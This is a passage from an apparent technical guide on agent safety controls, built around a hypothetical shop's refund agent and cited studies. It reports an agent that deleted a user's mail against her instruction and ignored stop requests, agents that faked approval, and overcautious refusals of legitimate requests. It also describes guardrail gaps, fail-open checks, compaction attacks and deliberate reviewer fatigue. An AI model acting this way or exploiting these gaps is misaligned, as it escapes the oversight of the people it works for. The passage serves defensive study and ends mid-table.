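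A specific notice reveals that a restricted document exists. Someone who can steer the agent's searches could try one topic after another and learn which ones the shop has restricted documents about. The notice is also easiest to produce with the weakest filter, which has already retrieved the restricted passage. With a separate store, the shop would need a second search with wider access to find out whether to show the notice.

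Showing the model everything and asking it to respect each user's permissions can lead it to refuse legitimate requests. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested this on database questions and found such refusals in the models that leaked less.

### Fields removed between tools

A single request can involve many tools, few of which need the whole customer record. Data minimisation means passing each tool only the data its job requires. *ToolMinimize* (2026) presents software that intercepts every tool call and trims the arguments before the tool runs. It works best when each tool's description marks the minimum data necessary. Otherwise, it relies on which fields the description lists as required or optional.

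Software that trims optional fields can disable a later check that uses them. Suppose a refund tool requires an amount and a customer but treats the order number as optional, and the payments team uses the order number to reject a second refund for the same order. If the trimming software drops the order number, both refunds go through. This example is an inference from how the software works, and nobody seems to have measured how often trimming disables a check in another tool. Marking the order number as necessary would fix the problem, but someone would then have to keep such marks up to date for every tool and account for checks that other teams run.

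*AgentRaft* (2026) approaches the problem from the other side and looks for calls that pass on too much. It flags a transfer when

D_sent ⊄ D_intended ∪ D_necessary,

that is, when some of the data sent is neither what the user meant to share nor what the task needs. Several language models vote on whether this is the case. The order number shows why the judgement is difficult, since a model that knows only about the refund would see no need for it.

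Trimming the result of each call separately also misses conclusions that depend on several results. A courier tool might return a customer's new address, an account tool might show that she changed her surname, and an order tool might show that an anniversary gift was cancelled. Each fact may be relevant to a delivery complaint, but together they suggest a divorce. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) built 1,000 test cases of this kind and scored task completion separately from whether the agent disclosed the conclusion, which the task didn't require.

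### Traces that collect what other controls separated

A trace records an agent's run, including the prompts, tool calls and results. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) considers traces essential for finding faults, spotting unusual behaviour as it happens and establishing who is accountable. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for working out which step made an agent fail, also treats the inputs and outputs of every step as essential.

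A full trace can undo the shop's other data controls. The redaction software hides Eva's card number from the model, but the framework records the refund call after the card number has been restored. The access filter hides the safety notice, but its log stores the text it removed. The retention rule deletes a customer note after 30 days, but a copy stays in the trace of any run that used it. A developer who opens the trace store to investigate a slow ticket can read all three, although no other system would have shown them to her.

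*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found at least one real sensitive item in the models' reasoning in 328 of 6,708 publicly shared agent sessions (4.9%). A company's private traces could contain more, because people may clean a session before sharing it and public sessions usually lack the customer records that private traces hold. Asking the agent to clean a session can add sensitive values to its reasoning, since the model may list them while working out what to remove. Sensitive data also enters traces by accident. Xia and Park found a password-like key in an agent's logs after a routine command printed the details of a running program.

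The main repair is to set logging rules for each field. The shop decides whether to record the value, mask it, leave it out or replace it with a hash, which is a fixed code calculated from the value. Hashing the card number would let auditors see that five accounts used the same card without seeing the number. An ordinary hash offers little protection here, because if the log also shows the first six and last four digits of a 16-digit card number, only a million combinations remain, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. The calculation therefore needs a secret key, which the shop then has to protect.

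Removing fields also makes failures harder to explain. The shop can't rerun a ticket without redaction unless it has the original data, which a hash doesn't contain. It could keep the originals for a few weeks in a separate store, accessible only for a named investigation, but it would then have another collection of card numbers to guard.

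## How can shortening an agent's history remove a safety rule?

Compaction replaces older text in an agent's context window with a summary. A language model chooses what to leave out, usually in the middle of a task, whereas redaction removes data that somebody has decided the model should not see. If the summary leaves out an instruction such as "ask me before you pay anything", the agent continues the task without it.

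Compaction keeps a long task within the context window and saves money. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found that tool results made up about 84% of the text in a coding agent's average turn. In four of their five set-ups, letting the history grow unchecked roughly doubled the cost of a task.

Compaction usually starts when

length of history ≥ α × size of context window,

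where α is a fraction such as 0.8. The framework sends the history to a summarising model, which may be the agent's own, and puts the summary in place of the old text. Some frameworks also keep the first request or the last few turns word for word.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which summarising shrank histories of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by a factor of 182 on average. The summaries were about as long for a history of 10,000 tokens as for one of 100,000, so a longer history leaves less room for each instruction. The summarising prompt also affects what is kept. Anthropic's default prompt asks for whatever would help the agent continue, such as the state of the work and the next steps, and an instruction to wait is neither of these.

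Suppose the shop's supervisor gives the agent 60 complaints about damaged parcels. She asks it to work out what each customer is owed, but to pay nothing until she has checked the list. After 40 complaints, the history reaches the threshold. The summary describes the task as refunding damaged deliveries, lists the amounts so far and names the next complaint, but omits the instruction to wait. The agent then starts issuing refunds. The refund tool still rejects anything above $100 without approval, because the payment software enforces that limit regardless of the prompt, but every smaller refund goes through.

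### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her post, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. OpenClaw began deleting her mail without waiting. Her screenshot shows that she told it to stop three times in three minutes while it kept running commands, and she had to run to the computer to end it. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, a public incident database entry, reports that she lost hundreds of emails, but its text is AI-generated and doesn't mention compaction.

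Yue says compaction lost her instruction. The same request had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was large enough to trigger compaction. Her explanation fits how compaction works, but the screenshot shows the agent's commands, not the summary that would confirm it. A lost instruction would also explain only why the deletions began, not why they continued after she told the agent to stop.

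Wang and colleagues built a similar task to test whether compaction could have this effect. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and had a mailbox of 460 messages. The user asked it to suggest messages to delete but not to act until told. At 100,000 tokens, the framework compacted the history using the same summarising prompt as OpenClaw. A scripted user then typed a phrase such as "Keep going" but never gave permission to delete anything. The researchers made 20 summaries and continued from each one with five different phrases, for 100 sessions.

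The agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions before compaction and deleted mail in 30 of them afterwards. The summary had dropped the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted mail in 28 of those (37%). When the summary kept the rule, the agent deleted mail in 2 of 25 sessions (8%). These numbers are less reliable than they look because they come from only 20 separate summaries.

In a larger study, *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) also found that violations rose after compaction, from 0% to 30% across 1,323 episodes with seven models. Violations stayed at 0% when the summary kept the rule and reached 38% when it did not. The increase was 8.3 times larger for an organisation's own policies than for general safety norms, probably because models learn general norms in training but know a supervisor's request to wait only from the context.

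### Why restating the rule did not stop every deletion

Wang and colleagues then reran the 100 sessions from the same summaries, but restated the rule in the first message after compaction. The agent still deleted mail in 13 sessions. In one, it wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails.

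The summary may partly explain why agents still delete mail after the rule is restored. In one session the paper describes, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam mail, which contradicted the restated rule. Agents may also become more likely to delete as they near the end of the inbox, with or without compaction. No session reached that point with its full history, so the experiment can't separate this effect from that of compaction, and compaction may not have caused all of the original 30 either.

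In any case, the rule in the prompt was not enough, because the delete tool had no approval check of its own and only the model's compliance protected the mailbox. A tool that waited for real confirmation from the user would have prevented all 13.

### How often summaries keep instructions

ConPACT, the test suite in the same paper, measures how often such instructions survive compaction. Wang and colleagues call them side constraints, which are instructions about how to do a task that continue to apply throughout it. They wrote 15, including limits on actions ("show me before you send"), limits on what the agent may disclose, and preferences about format. They inserted each into 50 long histories from each of three settings, normally in the first user message. Another model judged whether the summary produced by compaction still contained the instruction. A person who checked 50 of these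 judgements agreed with all of them.

| What replaced the history | Tool use | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last five turns | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Summary by gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| Summary by gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0 |
| Summary by GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| Summary by GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

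The figures are percentages of instructions kept. The average over every method tested, including some not in the table, was 17%. That average is a poor guide to any particular agent, because the results ranged from 0% to 98%, and without GPT-5.4-mini it would be 6%. GPT-5.4-mini also had longer histories and fewer trials than the others. OpenClaw's prompt has a section for the user's constraints, which seems to help except in chat. Each chat history joined about 128 separate conversations, so the way the researchers built the test may explain part of the poor result there. The best method kept only 28.6% of 126 real instructions that people had written in coding requests on GitHub.

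Users can make an instruction somewhat more likely to survive summarisation. Summaries generally kept instructions better when the history was shorter or the instruction came later in it. With one summariser, calling the instruction an important constraint raised retention in the tool-use setting from 9% to 22%.

Compaction can weaken an old instruction, but so can the instruction's position in the history. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b a choice between two responses, one of which broke the instruction. With the full history, including the instruction, the model chose correctly in 59% to 71% of cases, compared with 46% to 51% when nobody had given the instruction. Placing the instruction after the summary, just before the question, raised this to at least 93%.

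Wang and colleagues propose a repair that uses both findings. A separate small model reads each user message as it arrives and lists any instruction meant to last. After compaction, the framework adds this list to the end of the summary. This kept 90.3% to 95.1% of the instructions in the three settings, and the agent complied in 93.4% to 96.3% of cases. The extra model took between 0.03 and 13 seconds per history, depending mostly on the number of user messages. Telling the summariser to preserve every constraint worked much less well, and retention in chat stayed below 40%.

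The extractor was weakest on limits on actions, like the one the supervisor gave, and kept 88% of them on average. As described, it also only adds to the list. If the supervisor later says "go ahead and pay them", the next summary might drop her permission while the list still contains her original instruction to wait.

### Memories that lose their limits

Many agents also keep notes from one task to the next. A process called consolidation turns conversations into short facts, preferences and rules that the agent can look up later, and it can lose limits much as shortening the history can. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) collects several striking figures on this, but the results look more mixed in the original studies.

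One figure is that consolidation gave memories more authority than their source allowed in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. Suppose a courier's report claims that the kettle customer will accept store credit. She never said so, but the memory system stores "Customer accepts store credit", and next month the agent refunds her that way. The claim may even be true. The trouble is that only she could authorise that use of it. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this authority collapse. Their condition for a false upgrade is

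uses implied by the stored memory ⊄ uses permitted by its source,

meaning that the memory appears to permit at least one use that its source did not.

The study used 350 pairs of customer-service histories. In one history of each pair the user made a statement, and in the other the same statement came only from a tool, a document or the assistant. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one statement was upgraded, meaning that memory kept it without its limits. The remaining combination kept none of the 350 statements. On average, 17.8% of cases were upgrades, 8.2% kept the statement with its limits, and 74.0% produced no memory of it. Upgrades were therefore less frequent than a reader might assume from "48 of 49", but about two-thirds of the statements that reached memory had lost their limits.

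In a second test, Zhan and colleagues gave seven models the memory directly and varied what came with it. The table shows how often the models took the action when the source did not permit it and when it did.

| What the memory contained | Action not permitted (%) | Action permitted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| The claim and a general warning about unreliable memory | 26.2 | 26.1 |
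| The claim with its source in words | 40.5 | 53.6 |
| The claim with a correct authority label | 5.8 | 53.9 |
| The source in words and a correct label | 2.7 | 53.9 |

When the models were given only the claim, they acted equally often in both cases. The general warning made them act less often but did not help them tell the cases apart. A label stating whether the user authorised the claim did help them do this.

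Shah and Kathrotia's statement that storing such labels eliminated the unauthorised actions is true of one complete system, in which a model predicted the labels. The rate fell from 16.9% to 0%, with almost no change in completed tasks. Zhan and colleagues had chosen that system's labelling and acting models because they did best in earlier trials. In the test with correct labels, GPT-5.4 mini still took the forbidden action in 33% of cases, or 13% when the memory also described the source. Zhan and colleagues' labelling policy would also need changing for the shop, because it treats all tool results as unable to authorise an action, and the shop's agent has to rely on the order system to know what a customer paid.

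Memories can also become outdated. The shop used to let customers keep cracked kettles, and the agent has a note of that policy in its memory. The shop now collects them, but if the old note stays in memory, a search may return it alongside or instead of the new one. Deleting notes after 30 days doesn't reliably prevent this, since a note can become wrong on its second day.

Shah and Kathrotia, citing *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), report that a memory that keeps everything can do worse than no memory. *TEPA* simulated tasks in which the correct tool changed without notice. After a complete reversal, the success rate was 21.0% with a memory that kept everything, 30.9% with no memory and 95.0% with the TEPA system, which retires contradicted notes. The simulation used a fixed program instead of a language model, so the results illustrate the problem but don't measure how badly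 a real agent would do.

TEPA counts the results that support a note (*s*) and those that contradict it (*f*), and estimates the chance that the note still holds as (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2). It retires the note if this estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five results, or if about two-thirds or more of the recent results contradict it. The agent has to fail a few times before TEPA retires a note, which in the shop could mean several wrong refunds. When new facts arrive as plain statements, overwriting the old fact may be enough. In a test with a real language model, overwriting scored 89%, the same as TEPA, while keeping both the old and new facts scored 58%.

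### Recording what each step loses

An ordinary log of the supervisor's 60 complaints would show the refund calls but not the moment when the instruction disappeared. Shah and Kathrotia propose state-transfer auditing, which records every transfer of information within the agent system, including compaction, memory writes, tool results and rollbacks. A transfer can let in unchecked content, lose something in rewriting, or restore an earlier state only partly. For each one, the framework records what went in, what came out and which checks ran. Each record also contains a code calculated from the previous record, so later tampering is detectable.

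When compacting the history, the framework would compare the rules and identifiers in the original with those in the summary, and repair or reject a summary that had lost any. Ordinary code can match an order number exactly, but checking a rule needs a language model, because code can't reliably tell whether "the supervisor is overseeing refunds" still means "pay nothing until she approves".

Shah and Kathrotia tested this on 240 runs and planted faults in half of them. Exact checks alone found 91.7% of the faults and missed only rules lost through paraphrase. Adding model-based checks raised this to 98.3%, and neither version raised a false alarm. A log of tool calls caught 16.7%. Because the same people designed the faults and the checks, the test shows that the records can hold the necessary evidence but does not show how well they would work in a live agent. The cost and accuracy of the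 model-based checks on real failures are unknown.

These records, like full traces, conflict with limits on data retention, because tracing a memory to its origin requires keeping the conversation it came from for as long as the memory lasts.

### Which repair protects which rule

| Repair | What it preserves | What it costs | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning rules beside the summary | Instructions that the framework has identified | A few dozen tokens, plus a model call if software must find the rules | The agent may still disobey |
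| Replacing old tool results with placeholders | User messages and the agent's own reasoning and actions | Fetching old results again if the agent needs them | Rules inside tool results, and a history that still grows |
| Authority labels on memories | Limits on how the agent may use a claim | Usually a model call to assign the label | Wrong labels, and claims that never reached memory |
| Enforcement outside the context | The limit itself, whatever the prompt contains | Writing and maintaining the check, and handling blocked work | Rules that software can't test |

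In Chen's tests, pinning used only about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0%, although the method still fails in some cases. Chen also shows that an attacker can write text that leads the summariser to drop a rule, and this attack worked on every model tested. For that reason, Shah and Kathrotia propose extracting the rules from the user's messages before any outside text enters the context.

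Instead of summarising, an agent can replace old tool results with placeholders. Lindenbauer and colleagues replaced tool results more than ten turns old with a short note. With one large coding model, the agent solved 54.8% of tasks this way and 53.8% with summaries, at about half the cost of keeping everything. Shah and Kathrotia take this as a sign that rules are lost through rewriting rather than shortening. ConPACT suggests that shortening alone can also lose them, because keeping only the last five turns rewrites nothing and still lost almost every instruction. Placeholders should protect the supervisor's instruction because they leave her message in place, but Lindenbauer and colleagues did not measure whether rules survived. If the agent had looked up the returns policy with a tool, a placeholder would replace the policy once that result was more than ten turns old.

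Of these repairs, only enforcement outside the context doesn't rely on the model to obey, but many written rules have no such enforcement. Yan's *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined whether Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has built-in settings that could enforce the security rules developers write in its instruction files. Shah and Kathrotia put the share of rules without such a setting at 84% to 96%. Developers could still write their own checks for some of these rules.

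For the 60 complaints, the shop could restrict the refund tool to orders on a list that the supervisor has approved. The list has to be stored outside the prompt, and the tool has to mark each order as refunded. Otherwise an agent that lost track of its progress after compaction could use the same approval twice.

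## When does the framework run a check, and what has already happened by then?

A check outside the prompt, such as the approved list, protects the shop only if the framework runs it at the right step and before the payment goes out. The framework's defaults may not match what the check's owner assumes.

OpenAI's *Guardrails* documentation sets out when each check runs in the OpenAI Agents SDK, a software library for building agents. An input guardrail checks the user's message, an output guardrail checks the agent's final answer, and a tool guardrail checks a single tool call before or after the tool runs. If an input or output guardrail finds a violation, the SDK raises an error and ends the run. A tool guardrail can do the same, or it can reject the call with a message and let the agent continue.

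### A refund that passes through three agents

Suppose the shop splits its agent into three. A triage agent reads the ticket, an order agent investigates, and a refund agent pays and emails the customer. They pass the ticket along by handoff, meaning the next agent takes over the conversation. The developers give all three the same input check for hidden instructions and the same output check for promises the shop can't keep.

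Four of those six checks never run. According to OpenAI, input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that gives the final answer. Tool guardrails run only on function tools (tools that developers write themselves) that have a guardrail attached.

| Step | Does a check run? |
|---|---|
| 1. The customer's message reaches the triage agent | Yes, the triage agent's input check |
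| 2. The triage agent hands off to the order agent | No |
| 3. The order agent looks up the order and opens the receipt | Only if the lookup tool has its own check |
| 4. The order agent searches the web for the kettle's model number with a search tool that OpenAI hosts | No |
| 5. The order agent hands off to the refund agent | No |
| 6. The refund agent pays $64 | Only if the refund tool has its own check |
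| 7. The refund agent emails the customer | Only if the email tool has its own check |
| 8. The refund agent writes its closing message | Yes, the refund agent's output check |

Hidden text in the receipt enters at step 3, after the only input check has finished. The output check runs after the payment, so it can block the closing message but not the payment. It doesn't cover the email either, because the agent sends that with a tool.

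The gaps at handoffs are easy to overlook because the model requests a handoff in much the same form as a tool call. OpenAI's *ガードレール*, the Japanese edition of the guide, explains that the SDK runs handoffs through separate code that skips tool guardrails. Hosted tools and the built-in tools for running commands, editing files and controlling a computer skip them too. A developer can avoid handoffs by letting a manager agent call the other agents as tools, but the SDK currently has no direct way to attach a tool guardrail to such a call.

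OpenAI therefore advises developers to put the check next to the tool that has the side effect. A check on the refund tool runs no matter which agent calls the tool. Human approval also applies across agents, because a call to a tool that needs approval pauses the run even after a handoff or inside a nested agent.

Ready-made checks can leave similar gaps. OpenAI's *Quickstart* documents a separate guardrails library that plugs into the SDK. The library inspects each tool call for signs of prompt injection but applies its other checks, including the one for personal data, only where text enters or leaves the agent. If the order agent sent Eva's card number to an outside tool, the personal-data check would not run on that call.

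### A verdict that arrives after the payment

Even the input check on the triage agent may finish too late, because by default the SDK runs it alongside the agent (parallel execution) instead of making the agent wait for it (blocking execution).

Suppose the shop goes back to a single agent. The customer's message already contains the order details, so the model can propose a refund right away. The fraud check takes 800 milliseconds (ms). The model proposes the refund after 500 ms, and the payment takes another 150 ms.

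| Time | Parallel execution | Blocking execution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The check and the agent start | The check starts |
| 500 ms | The model proposes the refund | The check is still running |
| 650 ms | The payment goes through | The check is still running |
| 800 ms | The check reports fraud, 150 ms too late | The check reports fraud and the agent never starts |

On an honest ticket, the check passes and the two modes differ only in speed. If *c* is the time the check takes and *a* is the time the agent needs to complete the refund, then

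parallel time = max(*c*, *a*) = max(800, 650) = 800 ms,

blocking time = *c* + *a* = 800 + 650 = 1,450 ms.

Blocking adds 650 ms to every legitimate ticket to stop the occasional fraudulent one. With parallel execution, the payment goes through whenever *a* is less than *c*, so the protection depends on how fast the model is. If an older model took 900 ms to propose the refund, the check would finish 100 ms before the proposal and stop the refund. Replacing that model with the faster one would let the payment through, even though the check was unchanged and still gave the right verdict.

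The shop could recover most of the lost time by starting the check and the model together but making the refund tool wait for the verdict. A legitimate payment would then finish at 800 + 150 = 950 ms, and a fraudulent one would never start. The developers would have to build this wait themselves for every tool with side effects, but order lookups could run without it.

Checks that run in parallel can also interfere with each other when one of them changes the text. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* warns that this can produce wrong results, because the outcome depends on which check finishes first. If one check masks card numbers while another looks for stolen ones, the second may receive either the real number or the masked one. OpenAI's guardrails library avoids part of this problem by masking personal data in an earlier stage, before the model call begins.

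### How the SDK got a blocking mode

Developers noticed the timing problem early. In *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete*, rach (2025) proposed a change to the SDK's code in March 2025. In the developer's example, an agent that can delete files has a guardrail that forbids it, but the agent's first step might delete a file before the guardrail has finished.

A maintainer closed the proposal three days later, saying that the SDK was behaving as intended and documented, and that anyone who wanted the check to finish first could run it in their own code before starting the agent. When rach asked why, the maintainer said the reason was speed, because the agent has already made progress by the time the check passes.

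Another developer, adeelmc, reported in *Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised* that traces showed tools still running after the guardrail had raised its error. Those calls may already have been under way when the error arrived, so the report doesn't prove that the agent started new ones. The distinction would make little difference to the shop, since cancelling the agent doesn't necessarily recall a payment request that the payment system has already received.

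The blocking mode arrived in version 0.6.0 in November 2025, nearly eight months after it was first proposed. Parallel execution remained the default, so upgrading the SDK adds no protection until a developer turns on blocking for each guardrail that needs it.

The same release changed what an agent receives after a handoff. According to OpenAI's *Release process/changelog*, version 0.6.0 replaced the separate user and assistant messages from the earlier conversation with a single message labelled as coming from the assistant. Suppose the refund tool has a check that searches the customer's messages for her consent to store credit. After this upgrade, the check might find no customer messages and reject every such refund. A check for objections would also find none and let every refund through. OpenAI recommended testing the release with existing agents before using it in production, and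 made the single-message history optional in version 0.7.0.

### When the check gives no answer

A check can also time out or crash. LeanGuard then fails closed, but many products fail open by default and let the action through.

By default, a check that cannot run in OpenAI's guardrails library returns the same value as a check that found nothing wrong. The documentation gives the example of an invalid model name in the settings. One typing error could switch off the fraud check for every ticket, and a dashboard that counts blocked refunds would look as if there had been little fraud that day. OpenAI calls this default "fail-safe mode", which may mislead engineers who use "fail-safe" for a system that stops when something breaks. A stricter setting raises an error when a check cannot run.

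Elsewhere OpenAI recommends the opposite for authorised cybersecurity work, in which an agent may attack only agreed targets. Its advice there is to fail closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable. Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard*, which documents a security product for the SDK, describes a similar option in which the tool does not run and the agent receives a structured refusal if the product cannot evaluate a call.

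Each choice causes a problem in a different part of the shop. Suppose the fraud check is down for an hour, and during that hour the agent proposes 100 refunds of less than $100. If the check fails open, the shop pays all 100, including any repeat claims. The auditors look only at refunds above $100, so nobody examines these payments later. An attacker who learns of the outage, or can cause one, gets an hour without a fraud check.

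If the check fails closed, the shop pays no refunds, and 100 customers may write again. The agent may tell them they are not entitled to a refund, because a refusal caused by an outage can look like a refusal on the merits. If the agent retries every call, it adds work to a service that may have failed from overload. If the framework sends the refunds to the supervisor, she receives 100 requests in an hour when she normally decides ten a day.

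The shop could let order lookups proceed without the check and hold refunds until the check is working again. The SDK already supports this, because a run that waits for approval can save its state and continue later from the same point. The refund tool would then have to confirm that nobody had refunded the order in the meantime. The log should also record "the check did not run" separately from "the check passed", or the auditors won't be able to find the refunds that went out unchecked.

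A tool may also have acted already when it reports an error. Since version 0.8.0, when certain tools that run on the developer's own servers fail, the SDK can by default return an error to the model instead of ending the run. This helps when an order lookup fails. It is riskier when a payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, because the model receives an error and may pay again. Developers can restore the old behaviour with a setting.

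### Checks on the routes between agents

Tool checks do little about the messages agents send each other. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Oracle that inspects these messages as well as each agent's own steps. It can also cover opaque agents, whose messages the operator can see but whose internal steps it can't.

Suppose the courier runs its own claims agent, and the shop's order agent asks it whether a parcel was dropped. MAS-Guard would protect this exchange with two sets of rules that the shop writes. An Agent Charter defines an agent's role, the message formats and topics it may send or receive, and the capabilities it may use. The Control Plane lists which agents may contact each other and what happens after a violation. The shop could let the courier's agent write to the order agent but not to the refund agent. It could also bar the courier's agent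 from approving refunds, so that a reply saying "the customer is approved for $640" would be blocked even when sent to the order agent.

Ordinary code checks routes, formats and capabilities, while a language model checks whether the content of a message fits the Charters. When MAS-Guard can hook into an agent's internal loop, it adds local checks for injected instructions in user messages and tool results, and for tool calls that don't fit the user's request. It responds to each violation with feedback, a request for confirmation or a block. If checks produce different decisions, the strictest one applies.

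Kachuee and colleagues tested the system on six benchmarks with three agent models. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 27.1% to 4.8% with GPT-5.6-Terra, from 30.6% to 4.2% with Muse-Glimmer-30B, and from 30.9% to 8.8% with Grok-4.3. Scores on harmless tasks fell by 0.5 to 1.6 points. With GPT-5.6-Terra, another method that keeps untrusted text away from the planning model let 8.2% of attacks succeed and lowered the harmless-task score by 6.7 points.

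Tests with parts of the system switched off show where the protection came from. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.6-Terra. The averages for the two groups of benchmarks are calculated from the published rates, weighted by the number of attacks in each benchmark.

| Checks switched on | Four multi-agent benchmarks | Two single-agent benchmarks | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
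| None | 14.0 | 38.1 | 27.1 |
| Local checks inside each agent | 10.8 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| Routes, formats and capabilities | 13.3 | 37.4 | 26.4 |
| Routes, formats, capabilities and message content | 5.1 | 36.2 | 22.0 |
| All | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.8 |

The overall figure understates the effect of the checks between agents because more than half of the attacks came from benchmarks with only one agent. In the multi-agent tests, those checks provided nearly all the protection. They did so mostly by judging what messages meant, since many attacks used permitted routes and valid formats. In one case, an attacker posing as a director turned a quiz task for one student into a request for every student's records. The request passed the route, format and local checks, but the check on message content blocked it.

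The fourth row leaves out the local checks, so it is also the closest the experiments come to a system of opaque agents. It probably overstates how well MAS-Guard would work in such a system. The benchmarks exposed many tool calls and results to the checks, whereas a real courier's agent might expose only its final reply. If that agent emailed the customer or changed a claim on its own, MAS-Guard could neither detect nor undo the action. The design also assumes that the software connecting the agents is trustworthy and lets MAS-Guard intercept its messages.

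The results depend heavily on good Charters. An AI coding agent wrote them using each benchmark's documentation and sample cases separate from the test cases. For one privacy benchmark, the software also filled in a new Charter for every case from that case's own list of permitted and forbidden data. Few companies will have rules that precise for every ticket. No person was available to confirm actions during the experiments, so the system withheld any action that needed confirmation. A real supervisor might have approved some of the attacks, or allowed some harmless tasks to continue.

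A check between agents can cause a new failure later. In one harmless test case, a database agent had to send a list of departments to another agent, which would email it to an auditor. A rival guardrail, AgentDoG-1.5, blocked the message containing the list. The second agent still emailed the auditor, saying that the data was unavailable. In the shop, blocking a message about the kettle could likewise lead an agent to email the customer that the shop has no record of her order. MAS-Guard let the auditor's list through, but in another harmless case it blocked a request limited to permitted data.

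The local check on tool calls has gaps that matter for refunds. It checks whether an action fits the user's request, not whether the amount or recipient is right, so a $640 refund for a $64 kettle might pass. It also skips calls to any tool whose description marks it as read-only. If the payments team mistakenly labeled the refund tool read-only, refund calls would bypass someone else's check.

MAS-Guard also fails open. In the experiments, if it took more than 45 seconds to process an event, it would cancel any unfinished checks, record the timeout and let the event through. One of the six benchmarks consists of text that tricks a model into reasoning at length about an irrelevant puzzle, and similar text might slow down a guardrail that is itself a language model. Kachuee and colleagues cap how much their local checks can write, which should limit the delay, but they don't report testing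 attacks on the deadline. The shop would still want a fail-closed check on the refund tool.

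## What happens when people are asked to approve too much?

A check that cannot settle a case often sends it to a person. This is the cautious choice for the team that owns the check, but it uses up someone else's attention. The shop's supervisor now gets 200 requests a day instead of ten, because the fraud team sends her its doubtful cases. Nearly all the requests are harmless.

### One dangerous request in a hundred

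Suppose someone is asked to approve 100 requests in one afternoon, and one of them is fraudulent. If she approves them all unread, she makes the right decision 99 times. Reading each one for 30 seconds would take her 50 minutes, and she would still approve 99 of them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, cites earlier research showing that people pay less attention to a warning the more often it appears.

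Her approval rate would not reveal whether she had stopped reading. If she rejects the fraudulent request with probability *d* and each harmless one with probability *f*, then

expected approval rate = [99(1 − *f*) + (1 − *d*)] / 100.

Two reviewers can both approve 97% of requests even though one is careful, always catching the fraud and wrongly rejecting 2% of the harmless requests, while the other rejects 3% of all requests at random and catches the fraud only 3% of the time. To tell them apart, someone has to know which request was dangerous.

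In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires. The reviewer catches everything up to a threshold number of requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. If the threshold is 25, the reviewer has about a 56% chance of catching one fraud placed at random among 100 requests. A filter that forwarded only 25 of them would therefore help if it included the fraudulent one more than 56% of the time.

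Turan ran the simulation on 125 coding-agent actions, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. When every action went to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when only 64% of actions were sent. An attacker could also tire the reviewer on purpose. When the guard sent most routine actions for review, a malicious action hidden behind 50 harmless ones had a 40% chance of approval. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from real people, so these results show how extra review could backfire but not how often it does.

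### What Claude Code users approve

Most of the data on real approvals comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks users for approval before most file edits and shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured either figure, so the rise may not mean that people became less careful.

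The August article also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users evidently read some of what they are asked to approve, although a plan also gives them more reasons to object that are unrelated to danger.

Many users had also found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered a programming language such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks. A strict default can therefore leave users less protected than a looser one if they respond by switching it off.

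*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt told the user too little, for example by showing a command to run a script but not what the script would do. Some reports involved both problems. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so these counts don't measure how risky either problem is.

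People who turn off prompts may still be paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* also cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of answering each prompt, and an approval rate cannot measure that kind of attention.

### Paid testers compared with a classifier

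In an experiment, Anthropic got around the problem with approval rates by using a request it knew was dangerous. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, a language model that decides whether to approve actions in the user's place.

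| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
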